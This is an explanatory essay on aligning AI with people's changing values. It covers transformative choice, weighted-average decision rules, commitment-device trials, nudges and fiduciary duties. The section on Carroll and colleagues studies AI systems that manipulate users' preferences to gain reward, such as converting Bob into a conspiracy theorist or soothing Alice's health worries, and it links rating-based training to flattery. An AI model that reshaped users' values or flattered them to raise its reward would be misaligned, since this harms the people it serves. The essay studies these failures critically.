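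Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record what a person values, and why, separately from what she happens to want. They suggest several tests for what may count as a value. A value might have to be part of living well for her, which would exclude things she wants purely as a means, such as money. A new value might also have to improve on an old one, for example by addressing something the old one overlooked. If a user says she wants to be healthy, an assistant built on such a model would ask what she cares about in health. It might learn that she cares more about enjoying being active than about living as long as possible.

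In a method developed by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with a flat instruction, such as to tell her not to have one because the Bible forbids it. When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, they mentioned things such as whether she could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged which of two values would be wiser to follow in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" to find the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

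That is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but people can consider a procedure fair even if it has misidentified their values. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people discuss their values with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell their own views from those they have merely accepted from it. Interviews by a language model carry the same risk. Edelman and colleagues leave open how to distinguish real help with moral reflection from subtle manipulation, and whether the values people express in such interviews can reliably guide an AI system in ways they would endorse. They also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few exist.

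The proposal also doesn't determine how to weigh one lasting value against another. It might help with the smoker, if she regards her craving as something that merely happens to her. But Joe may value both his health and sharing a cake with his colleagues, and he may have good reasons for both. A thick model could record these values and reasons accurately without ranking the cake against the fruit.

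## Choosing when the choice changes what one wants

Idealised preferences correct a person's mistakes, but they start from the desires she has now. Some choices replace those desires. A woman deciding whether to have a child may value evenings with her friends and also know that, as a parent, she would rather spend them with the child. She will judge her decision by values she gained from it if she has the child, and by something like her present values if she doesn't. She might be glad of her choice either way, so knowing that she would be glad doesn't settle what to do.

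### The parent and the poet

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul drew attention to choices that change what the chooser wants. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what someone fundamentally cares about. Having a first child may be both. If so, a woman deciding whether to have one can't imagine each life and pick the one she would like better, because she can't imagine parenthood accurately and becoming a parent would change her preferences. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

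Pettigrew struggled for over ten years to decide whether to adopt. He had watched friends become parents, and they didn't seem to like their old friends any less. But some of them had come to rank time with their child above time with friends, after previously ranking it below.

People can also stop wanting a life after they choose it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. Encouraging him to live as a poet would help him get what he wants now, but he would come to dislike that life and no longer want it.

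### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice should treat her past, present and future selves as a group that has to decide together. For each way her life might go, she takes a weighted average of the utilities that her selves in that life give to it. She then picks the option with the highest expected utility, calculated from these averages.

This calculation uses her present probabilities. Someone choosing for a group can rely on her own well-informed beliefs without giving the others grounds for complaint, since they all want true beliefs. They would have grounds for complaint if she consulted only her own desires.

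His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. Police work leaves very little room for self-direction, so it would frustrate her now. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, and she expects police training to make her value conformity more. On a common scale, she gives police work a utility of 3 now and would give it 10 later if she chose it. She gives conservation work 5 now and would still give it 5 later if she chose it. The table leaves out her past selves and divides the weight between her present and future selves.

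| Weight on present self | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| 80% | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |

The verdict changes when the present self's weight passes 5/7, or about 71%. As a police officer, Aneri would give conservation work a utility of only 1, but the calculation leaves that number out. Her police self exists only in the future where she joins the police, so her utilities as an officer count only in evaluating that future.

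### Bykvist on prudence

Pettigrew's title echoes Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), which Pettigrew regards as the closest earlier attempt at the same problem. Bykvist considers someone who knows she will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she stays single. He argues that prudence depends on how she will feel about her life while she is leading it, and not on how she would feel about a life she never leads.

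Suppose that, if she married, she would give married life a utility of 4 and single life 6. If she stayed single, she would give single life 7 and married life 9. Either way, she would prefer the life she hadn't chosen. On Bykvist's view she should compare the 4 with the 7 and stay single, because the 6 and the 9 are the utilities she would give to the life she hadn't chosen.

The same reasoning deals with a harder case of Pettigrew's. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waited three months, the risk would be gone. Yet if she conceived now, she would probably love that child so much that she would be glad she hadn't waited. Her gladness depends on comparing her life with one she didn't lead, in which that child was never born. Without that comparison, she would weigh only what each life would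 be like to live. She would presumably love her child in either life, but only the child conceived now would be likely to get the cancer.

Bykvist and Pettigrew disagree about whether Aneri's present values should count. Bykvist counts only how she would feel about each life while leading it, so police work wins by 10 to 5, however much the prospect dismays her today. A person who followed this rule would have reason to accept almost any change that left her pleased enough with the result, including one she now finds repellent. Pettigrew includes her present values in his average, so they can tip the decision against such a change, but only if they have enough weight.

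### Comparing one self with another

Utilities have an arbitrary unit and zero point, so Aneri has to put both selves on one scale before she can average their utilities. Adding 5 to every utility of her future police self doesn't change that self's preferences. In a group with fixed members, the addition would raise every option's score equally and leave the ranking the same. But the police self exists only if Aneri joins, so the addition raises only the score of police work. With 80% of the weight on her present self, that score rises from 4.4 to 5.4, which changes the advice from not joining to joining.

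Pettigrew rejects several ways of fixing the scale. One is to give everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of more horrible forms of torture. Each new torture becomes Michael's worst outcome, with a utility of 0, and this raises the utilities of other outcomes. The utility of a lemon ice cream therefore rises, although nothing about the ice cream has changed.

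Another approach is to look for something whose value has stayed the same, such as eating chocolate ice cream. But Aneri would now be eating it as a police officer, and she values that whole situation differently. If she says she likes chocolate as much as ever, she can only mean that it adds as much to her life as it used to, which fixes the unit of her scale but not its zero point.

In his own solution, she compares changes in how much she values an outcome with differences between how much she values outcomes now. On her present scale, conservation is 2 above police work. If her later self could judge that she had come to value police work more by exactly that amount, its utility would have risen from 3 to 5. For it to reach 10, the rise would have to equal a present difference of 7. Two such judgements about different outcomes are enough to fix both the unit and the zero of her later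 scale.

People say things like "I've come to love this job more than I ever wanted the other one", so the judgement isn't absurd. But it is unclear whether anyone can make it precisely, and small errors can change the decision. In Pettigrew's story, police work will suit Aneri's new values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If the later utility of police work is therefore 5.5 instead of 10, she should join the police only if her present self has less than a fifth of the weight.

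She also has to make the comparison before the change, and Paul objects that she can't, because she doesn't yet know what the new life is like. In Pettigrew's framework, she can assign probabilities to the utilities her later selves might have. A prospective parent might think it 70% likely that she would come to value parenthood at 10 and 30% likely that she would value it at 2, which gives a weighted average of 7.6. She would have to base these figures largely on what happened to other parents, and Paul doubts that a choice made on such evidence would be authentically her own.

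Describing the outcomes is difficult too. The average can change if she describes the same future in more detail, for instance by distinguishing a shy child from an outgoing one. Pettigrew replies that she should include everything any of her selves will ever care about. But if parenthood would give her new concerns, she may not be able to list them yet.

### Who sets the weights?

Aneri's two verdicts came from the same desires and facts, so the difference between them came from the weights. The main complaint in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) is that, on Pettigrew's account, rationality requires only that the weights add up to one.

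Pettigrew does argue that some weights are more reasonable than others. He gives more weight to selves who share more of the present self's memories and values, because otherwise a person would drop her values whenever others were easier to satisfy. Past selves also have a claim if the person is now justly benefiting from their sacrifices. A woman whose younger self went without holidays to pay for a music degree might owe that self some music, even if she has lost interest.

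Burri tests the first idea on Fernando, who can commit part of his pension to charity now but knows that in retirement he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to the closer self favours charity, which seems right. But Fernanda wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later, so the same principle favours committing her money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later, morally better values. Pettigrew's theory allows this because it allows any weights, but for the same reason it can't require it. Burri still recommends the book, and doubts that any work in decision theory could give much more practical guidance.

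A person can at least set her own weights. If a system acts for Aneri, someone else may set them, and the system may also change what she wants.

### When a system changes the person it serves

Carroll and colleagues model choices that change what a person wants by letting actions alter the person's reward function. At each step the person is in a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions and has its own reward function. The system's action affects both what happens next and the person's next cognitive state. If one policy is best by every reward function the person might come to have, the system can follow it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which reward function to use to evaluate each step.

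In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure, which they call "influence", turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural outlook. Bob with his natural outlook values influence at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist values it at +100. Let both value doing nothing at 0.

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as it occurs converts him, although he would have objected. It loses 100 in the first step and gains 100 in each later step, so it breaks even after two steps and is 800 ahead after ten.

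Ten steps of influence are worth −1,000 by Bob's initial wishes, so a system that serves those wishes leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learnt what he wanted, serving his initial wishes means keeping him one. If he recovered by chance, the system would convert him back.

Pettigrew's weighted average doesn't remove the difficulty. If the natural Bob has more than half the weight, the average is higher when he isn't converted. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the average is higher when the influence continues, whatever the weights, because every self in that future approves of it.

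The numbers also can't show whether the change is a bad one. Suppose that "influence" is coaching that turns a man who hates exercise into one who loves it. The utilities could be identical to Bob's, and many people would welcome the coaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may depend on facts that the model leaves out. They compare eight candidates:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
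|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Invites the system to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, and favours converting Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Fixes the starting wishes, and may leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping people's values to improve, and can still invite influence |
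| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave the natural development of their values unchanged | Rules out good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still invites influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one reward function chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
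| ParetoUD | Those of every reward function the person could come to have, none of which may rank the policy below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD also requires that no other permitted policy score higher on one reward function without scoring lower on another. Carroll and colleagues designed it to allow influence that every possible version of the person would accept. For Bob, it permits only inaction, because his natural self objects to any influence.

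Derek's case shows why a system that serves people's initial wishes can still influence them. By his initial reward function, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him, even though each further step is worth −10 to him once he is a poet. The privileged reward has the same problem, because satisfying his idealised preferences might also mean turning him into someone who no longer shared them.

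Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider cases where a person can change from one reward function to another but can't change back. They prove that if the changed person could be more satisfied on average in the long run, a system that maximises satisfaction as it occurs will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead. A system that plans only one step ahead won't convert the natural Bob, because it accounts for only the initial loss. But it will show people clickbait, which pleases them briefly and later makes them trust the system less.

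Some existing systems resemble the first two rows of the table. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward. Language models trained on people's ratings of finished answers are close to final reward, which may help explain why they flatter their users.

The examples are tiny and show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. But Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system knew every reward function and how each action would change it, so better information about Bob wouldn't remove the problem. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose values are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

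Their model also can't directly express a person's wishes about how his own values should change. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. He expects spending time with his friend Gail to have that effect. A system that judged each conversation with Gail only by how much he values seriousness now might advise against a change he wants.

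### Has the person changed, or only the answer?

A system has to recognise a change in someone's values before it can respond to it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions, over as long as two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

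On average, these people changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed them least when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and more when the facts were evenly divided. The figures include changes within a single session, which are unlikely to reflect a new moral outlook.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models matched, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then grouped people by how stable their answers and fitted models were, and trained AI models to predict their choices. AI models trained on one person's answers had an average error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's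 answers, the difference was 5 points.

Some of that difference is unavoidable. If a woman gives a different answer to the same question a fifth of the time, a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong a fifth of the time. In three of four tests, the models became less accurate over time for the least stable group, which is better evidence of real change. But the study lasted only days, and the participants were lay people whose answers had no consequences for any patient.

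Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A system should probably ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect clearer priorities, but the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

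### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably shape people's preferences, and ask how to govern that influence. They treat preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to general values. These layers change over time, and people partly construct them through interaction, even by answering questions about what they want. A system should promote a person's well-being over the whole course of the interaction, as well as it can estimate it, within five constraints:

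- *Inner coherence.* Conflict between the layers of her preferences must stay below some limit.
- *Reflective endorsement.* By the preferences she has at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- *Bounded influence.* The system may shift her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity.* Factual errors that affect her preferences must not be expected to grow.
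- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Epistemic integrity is a useful addition to the model of Carroll and colleagues. It would stop a system from convincing Bob of false theories but allow honest coaching that taught someone to love exercise, even if the rewards in the two cases were identical.

Reflective endorsement is more doubtful because it relies on the person's final preferences. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his own conversion. Carroll and colleagues found the same fault in the final-reward objective.

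Another of their examples tests the constraints together. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant, trained to maximise her later satisfaction, finds that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating badly but feeling content. Her layers of preference may no longer conflict, and she endorses the outcome. If the assistant never misled her about the facts, it may have respected epistemic integrity too, which leaves bounded influence as her main protection.

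Kanwal and Tran sketch their proposal without testing it in experiments, and they leave open how to measure a shift in preferences, how large a shift to allow and what baseline to use. They suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also accept that limiting how far preferences move from what they would be without the system is inadequate when existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. A strict limit could stop an assistant from talking the smoker out of quitting, but it could also stop the assistant from helping her lose the craving.

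## When to hold people to their earlier wishes

Some people ask in advance for help resisting their own later wishes. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems, so she tells her AI assistant to refuse any requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant must then either override what she wants now or defeat the purpose of her first instruction.

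### Which wish should the assistant follow?

Alice predicted that she would ask for fast food and said in advance what the assistant should do when she did. If she had only said that she preferred salad, a later order could update that preference. But if asking for fast food is enough to cancel her instruction, she has no way to bind herself. In the classic precedent, Odysseus ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast while he listened to the Sirens, and to ignore him if he begged for release. They were right to ignore him because giving in would have killed him, the danger would soon pass, and they learned nothing from his begging that he hadn't predicted.

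Alice's situation is less clear. One burger won't kill her, her ban has no end date, and she may have a reason for asking that the assistant doesn't know about. Her doctor may have given her good news, or it may be late and every other kitchen closed. She is the one who will eat the meal and live with the results, and Strotz's complaint about obeying old plans applies here too. A ban that she can't lift gives the assistant a lot of power over her. If it has misunderstood her, she can't easily correct it, because she has told it to disregard her objections. Sugden's opportunity criterion doesn't help here, just as it didn't help with the smoker who asked a friend to keep her cigarettes from her.

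A third approach is to ask which wish she formed with better information and more freedom, regardless of which came first. The answer depends on what happened between the two.

| What happened | Wish with the better claim |
|---|---|
| New tests show that her health problem has gone | Present |
| A misleading article had frightened her into asking for the ban | Present |
| She is tired, hungry and passing a burger bar, as she predicted | Earlier |
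| The assistant has spent months soothing her health worries because this keeps her satisfied | Earlier |
| After long thought, she now cares more about meals with friends than about a longer life | Neither is better informed |

The last row shows the limit of this approach. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that when someone's values really change, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. Following her present wish still seems right here, because she asked for the ban to protect her from temptation, and a change in her values isn't temptation.

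The assistant may not know which row it is in, but a short delay can help it find out. Suppose Alice's values are the same as those of the smoker who bargained with her later selves. A burger is worth 6 tonight and going without is worth 10 tomorrow, which she discounts to 5, so she orders the burger. If she has to order a day ahead, she discounts the burger to 3 and going without to 3.3, so she doesn't order it. But if her tastes have changed and the burger is now worth 8 to her, she discounts it to 4 a day ahead and still orders it. So a rule that she can lift the ban with a day's notice would stop her from acting on the craving but let her act on the change of taste. It would also stop her from joining friends for an unexpected dinner, unless she had made an exception for that in advance.

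### What happens when people bind themselves

The ban is a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises one's own later choices. Many people use commitment devices on their phones and computers, such as a browser extension that locks them out of Facebook after 30 minutes. According to *SwitchTube* (2026), which introduces a tool of this kind, earlier research found that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more. Apple's Screen Time, by contrast, lets people easily ignore the limits they set.

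Economists have tested commitment devices in randomised trials, several of them in the Philippines. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a trial in which a rural bank offered an account that locked people's savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so its main attraction, apart from help with setting a goal, was the lock. Clients could withdraw the money early if they documented a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but nobody asked to do so in the first six months.

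Of 710 clients who received the offer, 202 opened an account. After a year, average savings in the group chosen for the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, an increase of 81 percentage points relative to what they had saved before. But half of those who opened an account made no deposits after the first (John 2016, *When Commitment Fails*). Of the 62 who locked their money until they had saved a set amount, only six reached it within a year.

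Some people lock money away for reasons other than fear of their own later choices. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that among married women with little bargaining power at home, being offered a commitment savings account raised spending on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances by 1,457 pesos. Some of these women may have wanted to keep the money from their husbands. Locking it away for that reason can serve a woman's present wishes as well as her earlier ones.

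Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a stricter contract in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a nicotine test. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. About 11% of those offered the contract signed up. The offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points, and a surprise test at twelve months found a similar difference. But John points out that 66% of those who signed up failed, and lost 277 pesos on average.

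For every hundred smokers who received the offer, eleven signed. About seven of them lost their money and about four passed. If the offer made no difference to those who declined it, about three of those four wouldn't have quit without it. Three people quitting may well be worth more than seven small fines, but the people who paid the fines were not the ones who benefited.

### Savers who break their own contracts

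John studied this kind of harm directly in a trial with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. Everyone received a personal savings plan and a free ordinary account. A random half could also sign a contract to make regular deposits. Those who signed set their own penalty for falling behind, which went to charity. A quarter were offered an account like the one Ashraf and colleagues tested, which restricted withdrawals but didn't require deposits. The rest were the control group.

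| | Regular deposits, with a penalty | Restricted withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Share who accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Average rise in bank savings among all those offered it, compared with the control group | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| What went wrong | 55% of clients broke the contract and paid the penalty | 79% of clients made no deposit after the first |

Regular deposits increased savings almost three times as much, yet most people who signed up lost money, usually about a day's wage. Most either stopped right after the first deposit or completed the plan. If bad luck had been the main cause of the losses, many should have fallen behind partway through. John attributes the losses to people choosing penalties that were too small. About 80% had picked the lowest penalty the bank allowed.

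A saver with quasi-hyperbolic discounting can make this mistake even if she knows that she is present-biased. Suppose a deposit costs her 100 when she makes it and is worth 120 to her later. She thinks her β is 0.8, so she expects the later benefit to feel like 96 when the deposit is due. That is 4 less than the deposit costs, so a penalty of 5 seems enough to make her deposit the money. In fact her β is 0.7 and the benefit feels like only 84, so she skips the deposit and pays the penalty without having saved anything. Someone who knew that her β was 0.7 would choose a penalty above 16, or decline the contract if she feared that an emergency might make her miss the deposit. Someone who thought she had no present bias would see no need for a contract.

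John's survey results fit this account. Among people with similar levels of time inconsistency, those who were more aware of it were less likely to sign, and less likely to break the contract if they did sign. John also finds some support for two other explanations, that savers were too optimistic about their income and that they came into conflict with others in their household.

### Does asking to be bound show self-knowledge?

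In theory, a request for commitment should show why someone changes her mind. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) distinguishes people who give in to temptation from people who discount the future because it is uncertain. If they understand themselves, people who give in to temptation will pay to remove an option, while people who discount for uncertainty will pay to keep their options open. People who don't understand themselves won't pay for either. On this view, Alice's request for a ban would be good evidence that she expects temptation and knows herself well.

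Ashraf and colleagues found some support for the connection. Before offering the locked account, they asked clients to choose between imaginary payments at different dates. Women whose answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account. The pattern for men was similar but could have been due to chance.

Later trials have been less encouraging. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020), Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger studied customers of two grocery delivery programmes, who chose food in advance and could change their order when it arrived, as many did. When the researchers then offered to hold them to their advance choices, about half accepted, but the people who had changed their orders more, and so might have needed a commitment most, were less likely to accept. The researchers measured the effect on welfare by the advance choices,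 by the choices on delivery, and by only those choices that didn't conflict. By all three measures, merely offering commitment did little good and might do harm.

Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues (2022) tested for confusion directly in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment with 1,248 gym members. Many accepted contracts that rewarded them only if they went to the gym often enough, and those contracts increased exercise. But about half of the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, which makes little sense as a defence against laziness. Signing up had little to do with how time-inconsistent people were or thought they were, and information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency reduced their demand for contracts. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made people worse off on balance, and that paying them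 a little for each visit would have been a better way to achieve the same increase in exercise.

None of this shows that Alice was confused. She had a reason for the ban, and unlike the savers, she faces no penalty if she breaks it. But her request is weak evidence that she knew how the ban would feel or whether it would work. An assistant could reasonably suggest a two-week ban before a permanent one, and ask her at the start what should count as an exception. The bank did something similar when it listed the emergencies in which it would release a client's savings.

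### Nudges and the approval they create

An assistant could also steer Alice without refusing her. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. Putting salads at the top of the menu is a nudge, and so is reminding Alice why she asked for the ban. Refusing to place her order is not a nudge, at least if she has no easy way around the refusal.

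A nudge leaves people free to do what they meant to avoid, so it may be too weak. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes an online course that students could enter only if they had booked a study session. It contrasts that course's success with an earlier course, in which suggesting that students schedule study time had no effect. The comparison is only suggestive because the courses differed and the later one wasn't a randomised trial. The later course also checked whether students kept to their bookings and applied the rule to everyone, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from making the bookings binding.

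Thaler and Sunstein judge nudges by the standard they set for the cafeteria, that people should be better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well for many nudges. A driver who takes the turning a satnav recommends and arrives sooner has no reason to object. But Paul and Sunstein's *'As Judged by Themselves'* (2019) points out that some nudges lead people into experiences that change their values, and that people may then approve of the nudge only because their values have changed.

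Suppose one assistant puts salads at the top of Alice's menu, and after a year she is glad to be eating well. Another puts burgers at the top and soothes her worries about her health, and after a year she is glad to have stopped fretting. She approves in both cases, so both assistants pass the test of later approval. Asking her beforehand would rule out the burgers, but it would also rule out nudging people towards anything they don't yet appreciate, such as a piece of music they would come to love.

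Pettigrew proposes a different test in *Nudging for Changing Selves*, based on his weighted average of a person's present and later utilities. Under this test, the later Alice's approval counts but isn't decisive. Suppose she rates a year of salads 8 now and would still rate it 8 afterwards. She rates a year of burgers 2 now but would rate it 9 once she was used to it. If her present self has half the weight, the burgers average 5.5 and the salads 8, so only the nudge towards salads passes. The nudge towards burgers would pass only if her present self had less than a seventh of the weight.

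This is an improvement, because a nudge can no longer pass just by making people satisfied enough with its results. But whoever designs the nudge now faces the same problems of scale and weights that Aneri did. A company that profits from selling burgers has an interest in giving the later Alice most of the weight.

### A duty of loyalty and care

Doctors, lawyers and trustees make decisions for others as fiduciaries, which means they have a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the people who rely on them. Loyalty means acting in the person's best interests rather than one's own, and care means being well informed before acting and guarding against foreseeable harm. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains how designers could build AI systems that meet these duties.

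Lawyers interpret loyalty in two ways. On the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the person's directions. That doesn't help much with Alice, because her two directions conflict. Always following the latest one would give her the burger but leave her unable to bind herself, while always enforcing the ban would leave her unable to lift it. On the best-interests model, a fiduciary has more discretion. Benthall and Shekman give the example of an email provider that accepts an instruction to delete messages but keeps them for a while so that an accidental deletion is easier to undo. An assistant could similarly hold Alice's order for ten minutes so that she could cancel it.

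Benthall and Shekman cite an argument by Puaschunder that a fiduciary handling people's data may have a duty to correct their time-inconsistent choices, and even to be more patient than they are. They suggest that a system could learn what someone values and then advise her as if she discounted the future less. If a burger is worth 6 tonight and abstaining is worth 10 tomorrow, an adviser with a daily discount factor above 0.6 would tell Alice to abstain. But the system would first have to learn those values from someone whose choices are inconsistent. As the example of Nora and Petra at the gym showed, quite different values can lead to the same choices.

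A fiduciary needs a theory of Alice's interests before it can be loyal to them. The law sometimes provides one for a particular role. Under the "prudent investor rule", trustees serve their beneficiaries by investing according to modern portfolio theory, and they needn't avoid a company because a beneficiary objects to its politics. A similar rule for diets would be easy to follow, but it would ignore how much Alice enjoys a burger with her friends. Such a rule would suit an assistant that only planned her meals better than one that helped her with everything.

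The duty is more useful against the assistant's own conflicts of interest. Whatever is best for Alice, a loyal assistant can't take a commission from a burger chain for reminding her that she is hungry. Benthall and Shekman also imagine a court case against a social media company whose service proves addictive. The company argues that it acted in good faith because people's engagement showed their interest. A court that considered research on addiction could find it negligent to treat engagement as a measure of people's interests. An assistant that soothed Alice's worries because satisfied customers stay longer might fail the same standard, even though she would be unlikely to complain.

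These duties don't yet apply to most AI assistants. Several bills in the United States would extend them to companies that handle personal data. The European Union already applies them to some intermediaries, but Benthall and Shekman describe the law as unsettled.

### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role instead of maximising a person's preferences. They argue that developers already train language models this way, though they don't describe it in those terms. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally want it, so their ratings are evidence of a standard for good answers.

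A general assistant should act as a good human assistant would. It should admit that it is unsure what the person wants. If she faces a hard choice, it should help her decide well without claiming to know which option is best. It should treat her values as sometimes more important than her latest request, and let those values change without manipulating or restricting them. It should also respect other people, so it might refuse to help her harm someone.

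This assistant would probably remind Alice of the ban and ask whether anything had changed. If she said that her test results were fine or that she had reconsidered what mattered to her, it would order the burger. If she said only that she was starving, it might suggest something else or ask her to wait. If she still insisted, the standard doesn't settle whether it should order the burger out of respect for her autonomy or refuse out of respect for the values behind her first instruction.

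The assistant's role does settle some questions that a theory of preferences leaves open. An assistant is there to help Alice run her life, so it shouldn't quietly make her easier to please, even if every later version of her would approve. It also doesn't need a complete ranking of her possible lives before it can ask a sensible question. But it still needs a partial theory of her interests, because it has to distinguish her values from her requests in order to put her values first, and it has to know which changes to her values are acceptable in order to allow only those. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of standards, and they think society will have to agree on one.

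They suggest training assistants on people's judgements of how an ideal assistant would behave. The people who judged Alice's case would have to decide whether her order was a lapse or a change of heart. They would often disagree, because some would think of a friend who was grateful to have been told no, and others of a parent who always said no. With an agreed rule, Alice could at least know in advance how the assistant would treat her ban, and decide whether to ask for one.

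## Whether unforeseeable consequences cancel the reasons to act

Suppose Alice's assistant knows exactly what she wants tonight and orders the burger. A courier rides across town to deliver it, holding up several drivers for a few seconds each. The assistant can foresee that Alice will enjoy her meal, but not what those delays will lead to. If the later effects matter far more than the meal, it is unclear why her enjoyment should count as a reason to order it.

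### How a few seconds change who is born

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both people's journeys home, which in turn changes the journeys of others. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who does different things and has different descendants.

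MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, estimate that an act has probably altered a conception if it slightly changes a total of 700,000 days in people's lives. This figure is cautious, because at one child per lifetime of about 28,000 days, those days would include about 25 conceptions. A single drive to the supermarket may disturb fewer days, but small delays can carry over into later days. Once a different child exists, the effects grow. Some people who exist only because of the drive will one day cause fatal car crashes, and other crashes won't happen because a careless driver was never born.

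Greaves rejects two reasons for ignoring these effects. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that remote effects die away like ripples on a pond, but they can include whole human lives. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose each effect makes the world better or worse by one unit, with even odds. After 100 effects, the total is on average about 8 units from zero, and after 10,000 it is about 80 units away.

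### Lenman's argument

James Lenman argued in 2000 that this refutes consequentialism, the moral theory on which only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Following MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), we can set out his argument like this:

1. Acts that affect who is born usually have enormous consequences that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts affect who is born, and a great many trivial acts do so indirectly.
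3. So the consequences we can foresee are a drop in the ocean.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.
6. In particular, we can't tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because that changed who was born afterwards.
7. But we can tell that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

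Lenman was criticizing a moral theory, but the first three steps of his argument matter to anyone who cares about consequences at all. Greaves points out that someone who cares only about their own family faces the same difficulty.

The argument gives us good reason to think we don't know which act will turn out best. Greaves agrees that we can never be much more than 50% confident about which of any two acts will have the better consequences.

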